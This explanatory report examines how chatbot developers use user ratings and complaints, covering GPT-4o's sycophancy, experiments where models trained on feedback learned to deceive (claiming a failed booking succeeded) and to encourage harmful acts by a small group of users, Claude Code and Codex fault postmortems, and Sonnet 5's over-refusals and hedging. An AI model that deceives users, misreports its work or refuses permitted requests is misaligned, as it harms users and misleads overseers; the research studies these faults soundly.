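Returning to an earlier version did not remove all the flattery. Sam Altman had written that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times points out that these included the March version OpenAI went back to. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. An A/B test compares a new version with the old one, so it can miss much of the problem if both flatter people.

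The sources also disagree somewhat about the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The Times reports that teams identified the cause as training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The postmortem says only that several changes may each have played a part. OpenAI could have tested the effect of the ratings signal by retraining the model without it and changing nothing else, but the postmortem does not mention such an experiment.

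OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when an A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

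### Experiments with training on user feedback

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown that training on users' approval could teach a model to deceive users, not just flatter them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave worse ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

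In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some gave it better ratings if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rated it this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give the others appropriate advice. It identified them from descriptions that suggested, for instance, that they were easily convinced, but the result also held in a version without that hint.

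A fault like this would be hard to find by sampling conversations, since about 98 in 100 would look fine. In the version with 2% of such users, the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were about the same as before training.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat a small group of users badly because their ratings reward harmful answers. It cannot show how often real people reward such answers, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. The main model was tiny by today's standards, but the researchers saw similar results with larger ones, and there is no obvious reason a more capable model would be worse at recognising such users.

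A later experiment at Meta used real people's reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart, called a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of answers got one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot whose training differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

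| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes came about because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. As a result, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye again and again to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

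The 28% rise is statistically solid, but it is a rise from 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million answers. To gain those 280 hearts, the developer changed the tone of many other answers, including answers to people who never react. The 9.7% rise is less certain. Han and colleagues' margin of error runs from about 1% to 19%, but they calculated it as if every prompt were independent. One person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

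The reward model was very good at predicting what users would like. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. A developer could therefore use it to forecast how users would react to a new version, but would need other tests to check the version's accuracy.

### What Claude users rate highly

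Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Conversations about relationships also stand out in *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a study of Claude that looks at how a chatbot can weaken people's control over their own lives. In the study, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that are not truly their own, or act against their values. One example is someone who sends their partner a message that Claude wrote and then says, "it wasn't me".

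A single conversation seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk was distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind of disempowerment.

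The ratings came from a separate set of about 564,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, judgments or actions. This pattern held across subjects, so it did not arise merely because people who talk about relationships rate more generously than programmers.

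Users gave much lower ratings when there were signs that they had actually acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, probably because those signs often included regret. But users who seemed to have accepted a false belief gave above-average ratings. Someone who now believes that their neighbours are spying on them, for example, has no reason to give a low rating to the chatbot that agreed.

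The researchers point out that people choose whether to rate, and that a rating covers the whole conversation. They also don't know how the same people would have rated a different answer. People who look for reassurance may simply give thumbs-ups more readily. But Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two kinds of reply and still found a preference for the sycophantic one, which makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

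In the same data, the share of thumbs-ups rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. The share of conversations with a potential for disempowerment also rose, but it stayed below 10%. Even if it had gone from zero to 10%, and every one of those conversations had received a thumbs-up, the share of thumbs-ups would have risen by only about two and a half percentage points, so most of the increase must have another explanation, such as better answers or a change in who gave ratings.

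The study also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers shared the users' preference. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, such as a request to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This is better than the ratings alone would suggest, but the reward model still did little to discourage such answers. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

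### Why developers still need ratings

OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. A user whose code will not run, or whose question the chatbot misread, is in a good position to know. A developer that ignored ratings would lose many such reports, most of which are not motivated by a desire for praise.

User ratings also limit how far a developer can impose its own taste. The usual alternative is to pay people to judge answers by written guidelines. As Han and colleagues argue, those guidelines reflect what researchers think users should want. If a developer is too cautious, its guidelines may lead the judges to favor refusals of harmless requests, and complaints from users may be the best evidence that this is a mistake.

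But users also object to justified refusals, and Meta's reward model learned to give some of these refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety signal to counteract the effect. A thumbs-down on a refusal is a good reason to read the conversation, but a developer should know whether the refusal was right before training the model to avoid similar ones.

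Answers that take over a decision raise a similar difficulty. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes genuinely want to defer to someone else, and that this is not always bad for them. A person who asks for a finished email and is happy with it may have knowingly chosen to leave the writing to the chatbot. A developer that trained the chatbot to question every such request would be replacing the user's judgment with its own.

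User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise within days that the GPT-4o update was a mistake. Using ratings to decide what to investigate is much safer than training models on them, because a person who investigates can see when a user was wrong.

### Ways to limit the bias

Meta's experiment gives some support for giving ratings a low weight. At a weight of 0.1, users gave more hearts, helpfulness fell by only 4%, and the researchers did not see the chatbot saying goodbye repeatedly. But the share of answers with a goodbye nearly tripled, so the low weight reduced the side effects but did not remove them. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but had not yet tried this.

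Another remedy is to measure users' longer-term satisfaction. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to weigh this heavily when using feedback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about how long they stay. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

Return visits are a poor safeguard against sycophancy. People were more likely to return to HH every day, and Cheng's participants were more willing to go back to the chatbot that took their side. Asking people a few weeks later whether the advice had worked out would probably be better. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted what they had done suggest that this would catch some bad advice, but it would miss false beliefs that users still held.

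Developers can also filter the training data, but Williams and colleagues found that this could make a fault less obvious without fixing it. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the data. A developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was going away.

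Separate tests for sycophancy do not depend on whether users liked the answer. OpenAI used such tests in its work on GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, according to the company's system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in conversations from early A/B tests, which it had not done in the April test, and found that it was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

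According to the blog post that quotes these figures, the improvement is welcome, but training against obvious flattery may teach models to flatter people more subtly. The booking assistant that learned to discourage travel is a small example of the same problem. Developers therefore need to keep looking for new kinds of sycophancy in real conversations. Anthropic looked for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found it in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026. Because people tend to rate such answers highly, a developer that looked only at thumbs-ups could easily have counted many of those conversations as successes.

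In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces these tests and reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and that same month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a target makes it harder for OpenAI to keep the promise it made in May to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if users liked the model.

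## Tracing a complaint to its cause

When complaints about a chatbot rise, its developer has to decide whether the rise is more than chance, reproduce the fault and find out what changed. The cause may be the model, the harness, the servers that run the model, or what users expect. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such searches, and OpenAI has published one.

### Deciding whether the rise is real

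Some users complain even when a chatbot is working properly, so a small fault adds little to the total. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and 1% of them normally lead to a complaint, which makes 1,000 complaints. If a server fault then spoils 0.8% of conversations, and 5% of those lead to an extra complaint, the total rises to 1,040. Chance alone moves the daily total by about 30 either way, so nobody could spot the fault from one day's count. If the fault spread to 16% of conversations, there would be 1,800 complaints and the rise would be obvious.

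The developer could find the smaller fault much sooner if it knew which server had handled each conversation. The 800 conversations on the faulty server would produce about 48 complaints instead of the normal eight.

Test scores are noisy too. Marginlab, an outside service, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and publishes the share it solves. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one day's score has to change by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 over about a month (1,400 tasks). A fault that lowered the score by three points would therefore probably not show in a week's results, though it could in a month's.

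A drop on a noisy benchmark can still reflect a real fault. In January 2026, people on the forum Hacker News discussed a drop on a daily benchmark of this kind. A researcher behind SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, thought much of the movement could be chance and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. But Thariq Shihipar, of the Claude Code team, confirmed that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it two days later.

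### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause of a fault, engineers try to change one thing at a time. If a prompt gets bad answers in Claude Code but good ones when they send it straight to the model, they should look at the harness. If it fails on only one type of chip, the servers are the likely cause. They can also compare last month's version with this month's. If none of these comparisons shows a difference, users may have become harder to please or started asking for more difficult things. A developer can easily settle on that explanation too early, because the main evidence for it is the failure to find anything else.

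Some parts of a harness are riskier to change than others. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study that linked drops in quality most often to the code that passes requests to the model. The study also found it risky to change what information the model receives, and less risky to change plugins and security settings. An engineer with no other clue could sensibly start by checking for changes to that code and to the information the model receives.

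The product may also have switched models, as Claude Fable does for some biology requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, safety measures could reroute requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to another model, and at the time only a test version of the Codex program notified users of the rerouting.

### Three server faults in August 2025

In its postmortem of 17 September 2025, Anthropic describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude. The company published the share of traffic affected for only one of them.

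| Fault | Began | Models affected | Share of requests | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Stray characters and broken code in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 2 September at the latest |
| Errors in choosing the next word | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | 4 September |

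The wrong servers were being prepared for very long conversations. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more short requests to them. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change because it looked so ordinary. The worst hour came on 31 August. The fault was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so two customers using the same model could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong.

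The third fault had the longest history. A chatbot writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and drawing one of the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that on Google's TPU chips the most probable word was sometimes dropped, because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different words first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they corrected the precision. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong words, and whether it did could depend on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

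Anthropic saw this fault in Haiku 3.5 and removed the change there. Users' reports about Opus 3 then matched the same fault, so the company removed the change from that model too. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but removed the change anyway. That was sensible, because undoing a recent change can take much less work than proving that it did harm.

Fixing a fault in one model did not always fix it in the others. Willison quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said that a change to its servers had degraded some Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours, until 28 August. Those dates match the ones the postmortem gives for the stray characters, which kept appearing in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Engineers seem to have fixed the problem in one model before they knew that another had it.

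Anthropic also publicly reported a fix before it was complete. The 9 September entry in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the wrong-server fault as resolved. According to the postmortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's until 16 September. A user who complained on 10 September that answers were still bad may well have been right.

Before each change, Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and tried the change on a small group of users. These checks did not reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It can write a line of broken code, then correct it and pass the test, but a user watching the session still sees the mistake. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy tests. It has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and has promised to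 run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

### When engineers may not read the conversation

Anthropic's privacy controls hinder its engineers more with some faults than with others. To find misdirected requests, an engineer needs to know which server answered but doesn't need to read the text. Software can search for Thai characters in answers to English questions without showing the answers to anyone, and Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to the checks it runs before each change.

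A fault in behaviour is harder to find this way. If a user says Claude forgot an earlier decision, somebody probably has to read the session to see whether it did. The developer can ask the user to send it, and many programmers will, but a lawyer or a doctor may not be allowed to. Anthropic has promised tools that will help engineers investigate complaints without giving up users' privacy, but does not explain in the postmortem how they will work.

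### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's second postmortem covers three changes to the Claude Code harness. The first began in February 2026, when users told the company that Opus 4.6, at its high effort setting, sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic tested medium effort, found it slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and made it the default on 4 March.

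Users soon wrote that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The tests had predicted this, but Anthropic had misjudged how much people would mind. It had announced the lower default in a message inside the program, but one programmer wrote on Hacker News that they learned of it only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April it restored the higher default.

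The second change, on 26 March, contained the bug that made Claude forgetful. Claude Code keeps a temporary copy of each conversation so that the model does not have to reprocess everything on every turn. The copy expires when a session has been idle long enough. Engineers wanted to reduce the processing needed to resume such a session by dropping Claude's old reasoning once, but the program kept dropping it.

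The bug also made the temporary copies useless, because the conversation kept changing. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits too soon, which had looked like a separate problem. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* describes two other changes that could have produced the same complaint. On the same day as the bug, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their allowance faster at busy times, and said that about 7% of them would hit limits they would not have hit before. On 6 March it had also shortened the life of some temporary copies from an hour to five minutes. One user who had analysed nearly 120,000 requests blamed that change for higher consumption, but Anthropic disputed this. A user who ran out of allowance in early April could not have known which of the three was responsible.

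The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and weeks of staff use, partly because many employees were using a different build from the public. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the public build. Anthropic has since promised to move more staff to the public build, but that alone would probably not have caught this bug.

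Some customers routinely work in sessions they have left idle, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test that always starts a new session cannot reveal a fault that begins after a session has been idle for an hour.

The third change, on 16 April, was the instruction to keep final answers short, which also limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Engineers deleted lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found the 3% drop that this instruction caused in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief still in place afterwards. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise",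 which are not the ones Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be true.

The 3% applies to one instruction on one test. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His figure combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks at a single company, and could reflect several changes. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the changes' combined effect, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to what most users experienced.

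Anthropic checked its servers much faster than in 2025. It says it could immediately confirm that they were working properly, which left the harness as the most likely cause. The tests it had promised the year before may have helped, but they could do little to reveal a fault in a different part of the product.

Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model separately whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent will get a longer trial and reach users gradually. The company also asked Claude to review the code that had contained the reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but a test on one known bug cannot measure how often a reviewer raises false alarms.

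### What 6,852 session files could show

Stella Laurenzo posted her complaint about Claude Code on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem. The data came from the programmer Ben Vanik's logs, and Claude wrote the analysis, according to Vanik's copy of it, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The logs run from 30 January to 1 April.

The most useful figures are counts of what Claude did. Until 12 February it read 6.6 files for every edit. Between 8 and 23 March it read 2.0, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Vanik interrupted it 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the earlier period and 5.9 times in the later one. An engineer at Anthropic could calculate the same figures for other customers and see whether they had changed too.

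However, the baseline for this comparison is weak. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the earlier period and 15,000 in the later one. The ratio of reads to edits was also unstable before anyone noticed a problem, falling from 21.8 in the first week of the logs to 6.3 in the second.

Vanik had also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and by early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. That could alter how much Claude reads before an edit even if the model and harness stayed the same. A fairer test would compare similar tasks on the same project, with the same number of sessions running at once.

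Other figures in the analysis are weaker still. Vanik wrote a program to catch phrases such as "should I continue?" and force Claude to go on working. It caught 173 of them after 8 March and none before. But he had added each phrase after a particular incident, and the analysis describes the program as unnecessary in the good period, so it may have caught none before 8 March only because it was not yet running. The cost comparison also looks wrong. It counts 1,498 requests to Claude in February and 119,341 in March, yet the figures on editing imply about 16,000 tool calls by 12 February. Many of the February requests are probably missing.

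According to the analysis, Anthropic reduced Claude's reasoning and then hid it from users. The logs no longer contained the hidden reasoning, so Claude estimated its length from an encoded field in the logs, which had closely tracked the length of the reasoning while both were visible. By this estimate, the reasoning had become 67% shorter in late February, before Anthropic began hiding it.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw. He named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning: adaptive reasoning, in which the model decides how long to think, and the medium effort default. The table lists the possible causes alongside the dates of the logs.

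| Change | Date in 2026 | Could it explain the decline in the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive reasoning became the default | 9 February | The date fits |
| Default effort fell to medium | 3 or 4 March | Only the later part |
| Claude Code hid the reasoning | 5 to 12 March | No, if it affected only the display |
| Bug deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | Only the last week |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | No, the logs had ended |

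The dates fit the postmortem's three causes less well than the symptoms do, which InfoQ noted were a close match. The decline in reading began in mid-February, before any of the three causes, and the last cause came two weeks after Laurenzo's complaint. Vanik also wrote in the discussion with Cherny that he had been using maximum effort with adaptive reasoning switched off. If those settings were in place throughout and worked properly, neither default would have affected him.

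The postmortem confirms that Claude Code had got worse for many people, and that lower effort and lost reasoning were among the causes, but it doesn't explain most of the decline in these logs. Nor does it support Vanik's theory that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy, which the company denies. In his own data, the estimated reasoning after 8 March was shorter outside working hours than during them. This was the reverse of the pattern he had set out to test, yet the analysis still concluded that load was the reason.

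### What five transcripts could show

In the same discussion another programmer said Claude was rushing its work even at high effort. Cherny asked for the identification numbers that Claude Code produces when a user files a bug report, and a third user posted several. Within hours Cherny had read five transcripts.

Every request in them had asked for high effort, so the new default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made something up, such as a version number or a list of software packages. The turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive reasoning was giving some turns too little thought, and suggested switching it off.

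The user who sent the transcripts tried this and still got poor results, though someone else reported a huge improvement. Cherny's evidence was suggestive, but it came from sessions that a user picked because they went badly. To test the idea, Anthropic would need to know how often Claude skips its reasoning and still gets the answer right. The postmortem does not list adaptive reasoning among the causes, and there is no public account of how the inquiry into it ended.

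Still, with five complete transcripts, an engineer ruled out one cause and named another in an afternoon. The analysis of 6,852 files was much better at persuading people that there was a problem worth looking into.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI had a similar experience in the autumn of 2025 and found no single large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company's Codex team investigated growing public complaints that its coding assistant had got worse since the launch of a new model on 15 September. Neither the team's own use nor its main statistics showed a problem, but the team still assigned some of its best engineers to the question full time for a week.

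The team first made faults easier to trace. It changed the feedback command so that engineers could follow a reported conversation to the machine that had answered it, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All employees switched to the same setup as customers. Engineers also removed more than 60 internal switches that turned features on and off, because each one could make the product behave differently for different users. Then the investigators came up with possible causes and checked them one by one.

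They found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and they took it out of service. A bug made Codex change language in the middle of an answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When an edit failed, Codex sometimes deleted a file and wrote it again, which is risky if something interrupts it halfway.

Part of the decline came from how people used the product. When a conversation gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues from there. More sessions were reaching that point, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. A user who had moved to longer tasks could therefore see Codex get worse without any change to the software. The team improved the summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

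Some complaints described a real experience but suggested the wrong cause. Users said Codex had become slower, while OpenAI's measurements showed its response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying a failed step and waiting longer before each attempt, so the task took longer even though the servers were faster.

The team also published the possible causes it had ruled out. Two stray line breaks in the text that describes the model's tools had made no difference, and two months of changes to the instructions had not caused a decline. This is more informative than a bare denial because outsiders can see which causes the company checked and which it didn't.

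*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user's account by johnzfitch, describes a fault that OpenAI missed despite testing every version from 0.40 onwards. The fault arrived with version 0.43 on 1 October, in a security measure that runs as the program starts. On 8 January 2026 the user sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect, and the company had a fix the next day. The account does not establish how many people the fault affected, so OpenAI may still have been right that no large fault caused most of the complaints. The fault was also in a part of the harness that the study Vaughan describes rates as low risk.

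### When nobody finds a fault

Anthropic's response to the complaints of August 2024 is the clearest case of a developer investigating and reporting that it found nothing. It said it had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the systems that served it. The Decoder notes that users had made similar complaints that April, which Anthropic also denied, and that some of those users later said performance was back to normal. A temporary fault may have gone away, or they may have happened to get a run of bad answers and then a run of good ones.

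Anthropic did not publish its method in 2024, so its finding is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. Even if a developer has changed nothing, there may still be a fault, because an old bug can start to matter when users bring new kinds of work. Users' expectations also rise over time, which can lead to complaints. The best way to test that explanation is to run old prompts again. If the model answers them as well as it did before, the users have probably changed.

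The developer's denial should not settle the matter on its own. On 11 April 2026, the day after Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug, Shihipar said that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about Claude, according to VentureBeat. He may have meant only the claim that Anthropic weakened Claude to save computing power, but many customers would have taken him to mean that nothing was wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* points out that when users think a model has got worse, the cause is often a fault in the software around it. Customers can therefore be right that the product is worse even if the model has not changed.

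### What makes a report usable

Anthropic credited users with finding the 2026 faults by sending feedback from inside Claude Code or posting specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

If a user reports the exact time of a bad answer, an engineer can check it against the record of recent changes. The complaint "Claude got worse this month" would have fitted any of the three server faults in 2025, but a report that the trouble started on the afternoon of 29 August would have pointed to the traffic change.

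The version number does the same for the harness, and reports about a product like Claude Code should also include the settings. Cherny needed the effort level to rule out the new default as the cause.

A full transcript shows what came before the bad answer. For example, one bug made Claude forgetful after a session had been idle for an hour, and a screenshot of the forgetful answer would not show the idle time. The transcript should also include the tool calls, since a model's description of its own work can be wrong.

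A prompt that lets others reproduce the failure is harder to produce, because a chatbot's answers vary. The user should try the prompt many times and report how often it fails, since one failure is weak evidence that the assistant has changed. Suppose a prompt fails twice in 20 attempts on an old version and nine times in 20 on a new one. A difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so an engineer would have good reason to investigate.

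Comparing with an earlier version is often the hardest part. Users can install an old copy of Claude Code, and if it works well with today's model, the fault is probably in the new copy. But they can't go back to last month's servers or to a model the developer has withdrawn. Saved transcripts are the next best thing, although Vanik warned that Claude Code deletes them after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting.

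Developers could make these comparisons easier by announcing changes promptly. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, notes that about seven weeks passed between the first change to Claude Code and the full explanation. He argues that a company should tell users it is investigating even before it knows the cause. If customers had known in March that three or four things had changed, and on which days, they could have switched some of them back and reported which one made the difference.

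## How the three sources compare with systematic evaluation

Staff use, public posts and explicit reports all depend on a person noticing something. Systematic evaluation is planned in advance, so it takes longer to cover a new fault but is much better for counting how often faults occur.

| Source | Whose use it covers | Speed | Context available | Can it estimate prevalence? | Main bias | Typical blind spot |
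|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Employees, mostly coding | Often before launch | Full session, and the person who ran it | Only among staff, through monitoring | Expert users, technical work | Distress, companionship, other languages |
| Public posts | People who choose to post | Minutes to days | Often just a screenshot | No | Shocking cases spread furthest | Dull or private faults |
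| Ratings and reports | Users who press a button or write in | Minutes, though trends take longer | Usually the whole conversation | Only with a correction from a random survey | Strong feelings, habit | Faults that users cannot notice |
| Systematic evaluation | Simulated users or sampled conversations | Hours to weeks | Full transcript, often with the model's reasoning | Yes, if the sample is random | What the designers thought of | Very rare or unimagined faults |

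A developer can rarely use the same source to find a fault quickly and to measure reliably how common it is. Someone can post a screenshot a minute after a bad answer. To measure how common the fault is, the developer has to define it, choose which conversations to examine and check that the judge, usually another model, can recognise it. The sources can also lead to different conclusions about whether a new model is better than the old one, and two of Anthropic's system cards give enough detail to show how.

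### Impressions and measurements of Sonnet 5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic gave snapshots of it to employees and some outside pilot users. The system card, dated 30 June 2026, summarises their feedback and separately reports the company's tests, including an automated behavioural audit of about 2,900 sessions. The table compares the feedback with the test results on four themes, with Sonnet 4.6 as the previous model.

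| Theme | What staff reported | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Too many, especially with reasoning switched off and in earlier snapshots | About as many unjustified refusals as Sonnet 4.6 in the audit |
| Preachiness | Too much, in the same conditions | Slightly more discouraging or moralising replies than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Tone | Cooler than Sonnet 4.6 in personal conversations | No improvement in warmth |
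| Sycophancy | Less than before | Less than before |

The outside pilot users broadly agreed about refusals, coolness and sycophancy. Anthropic says that some of the feedback does not match the trends it measured, but that none of it meaningfully contradicts the tests. It does not say which parts don't match. Of the four themes, refusals seem the most likely mismatch, because staff complained about them but the audit found no clear change.

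The staff could still have been right, because an average can hide a problem that affects only some users. If a tenth of sessions have reasoning switched off, and the rate of unjustified refusals rises from 2% to 4% in those sessions but falls from 2% to 1.8% in the rest, the overall rate stays at about 2%. People who work with reasoning off will still see twice as many unjustified refusals.

Employees may also have been comparing Sonnet 5 with a different model. The audit found slightly more unjustified refusals in Sonnet 5 than in more capable recent models, so employees who normally used one of those would have been right that Sonnet 5 was quicker to refuse. In a narrower test of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. That test may better reflect the work of Anthropic's engineers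 than an average across the audit, which consisted mostly of edge cases.

However, the complaints were stronger about earlier snapshots, while the tests measured the final model. Some staff may have accurately described a fault that Anthropic had reduced by release.

The reports about tone and sycophancy may describe a single change, since Anthropic suggests that the rise in discouraging replies could be connected to the fall in flattery. A reply that no longer calls a weak business plan brilliant can easily sound cold, particularly to someone used to the old model. The audit scores warmth and sycophancy separately, and neither score shows which balance users would prefer.

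Staff also complained that Sonnet 5 hedged too much on factual questions. In Anthropic's closed-book test of factual knowledge, the model declined to answer 26.6% of the questions, more than any earlier model in the comparison. Its wrong answers fell to 26.5%, from 35.0% for Sonnet 4.6. People using the model noticed when it didn't answer, but couldn't easily tell that it was making fewer errors. It is unclear whether this trade-off was deliberate, since Anthropic says problems in the second half of training may partly explain the results.

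Another complaint was that the model was too quick to suspect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the assistant. In one browser test without extra safeguards, 0.93% of attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 50.7% against Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement, but the test counts only successful attacks. A model that treated every web page as hostile would get a perfect score, and the people trying to browse with it would be the first to find that it was useless for browsing.

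### Two tests of Opus 4.6 that disagree

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic turned user feedback into measurements. It had Opus 4.5 read the conversations that users had rated or safety filters had flagged, and judge how well Claude had followed its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Researchers grouped the problems and picked out seven common and serious kinds:

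- giving in to improper requests over a long conversation
- dropping an opinion as soon as the user disagrees
- inventing facts or citations
- unprovoked hostility
- false statements about what Claude or its apps can do
- misstating how much of a task is finished
- inflated praise of the user's work

Anthropic counted these faults in two ways.

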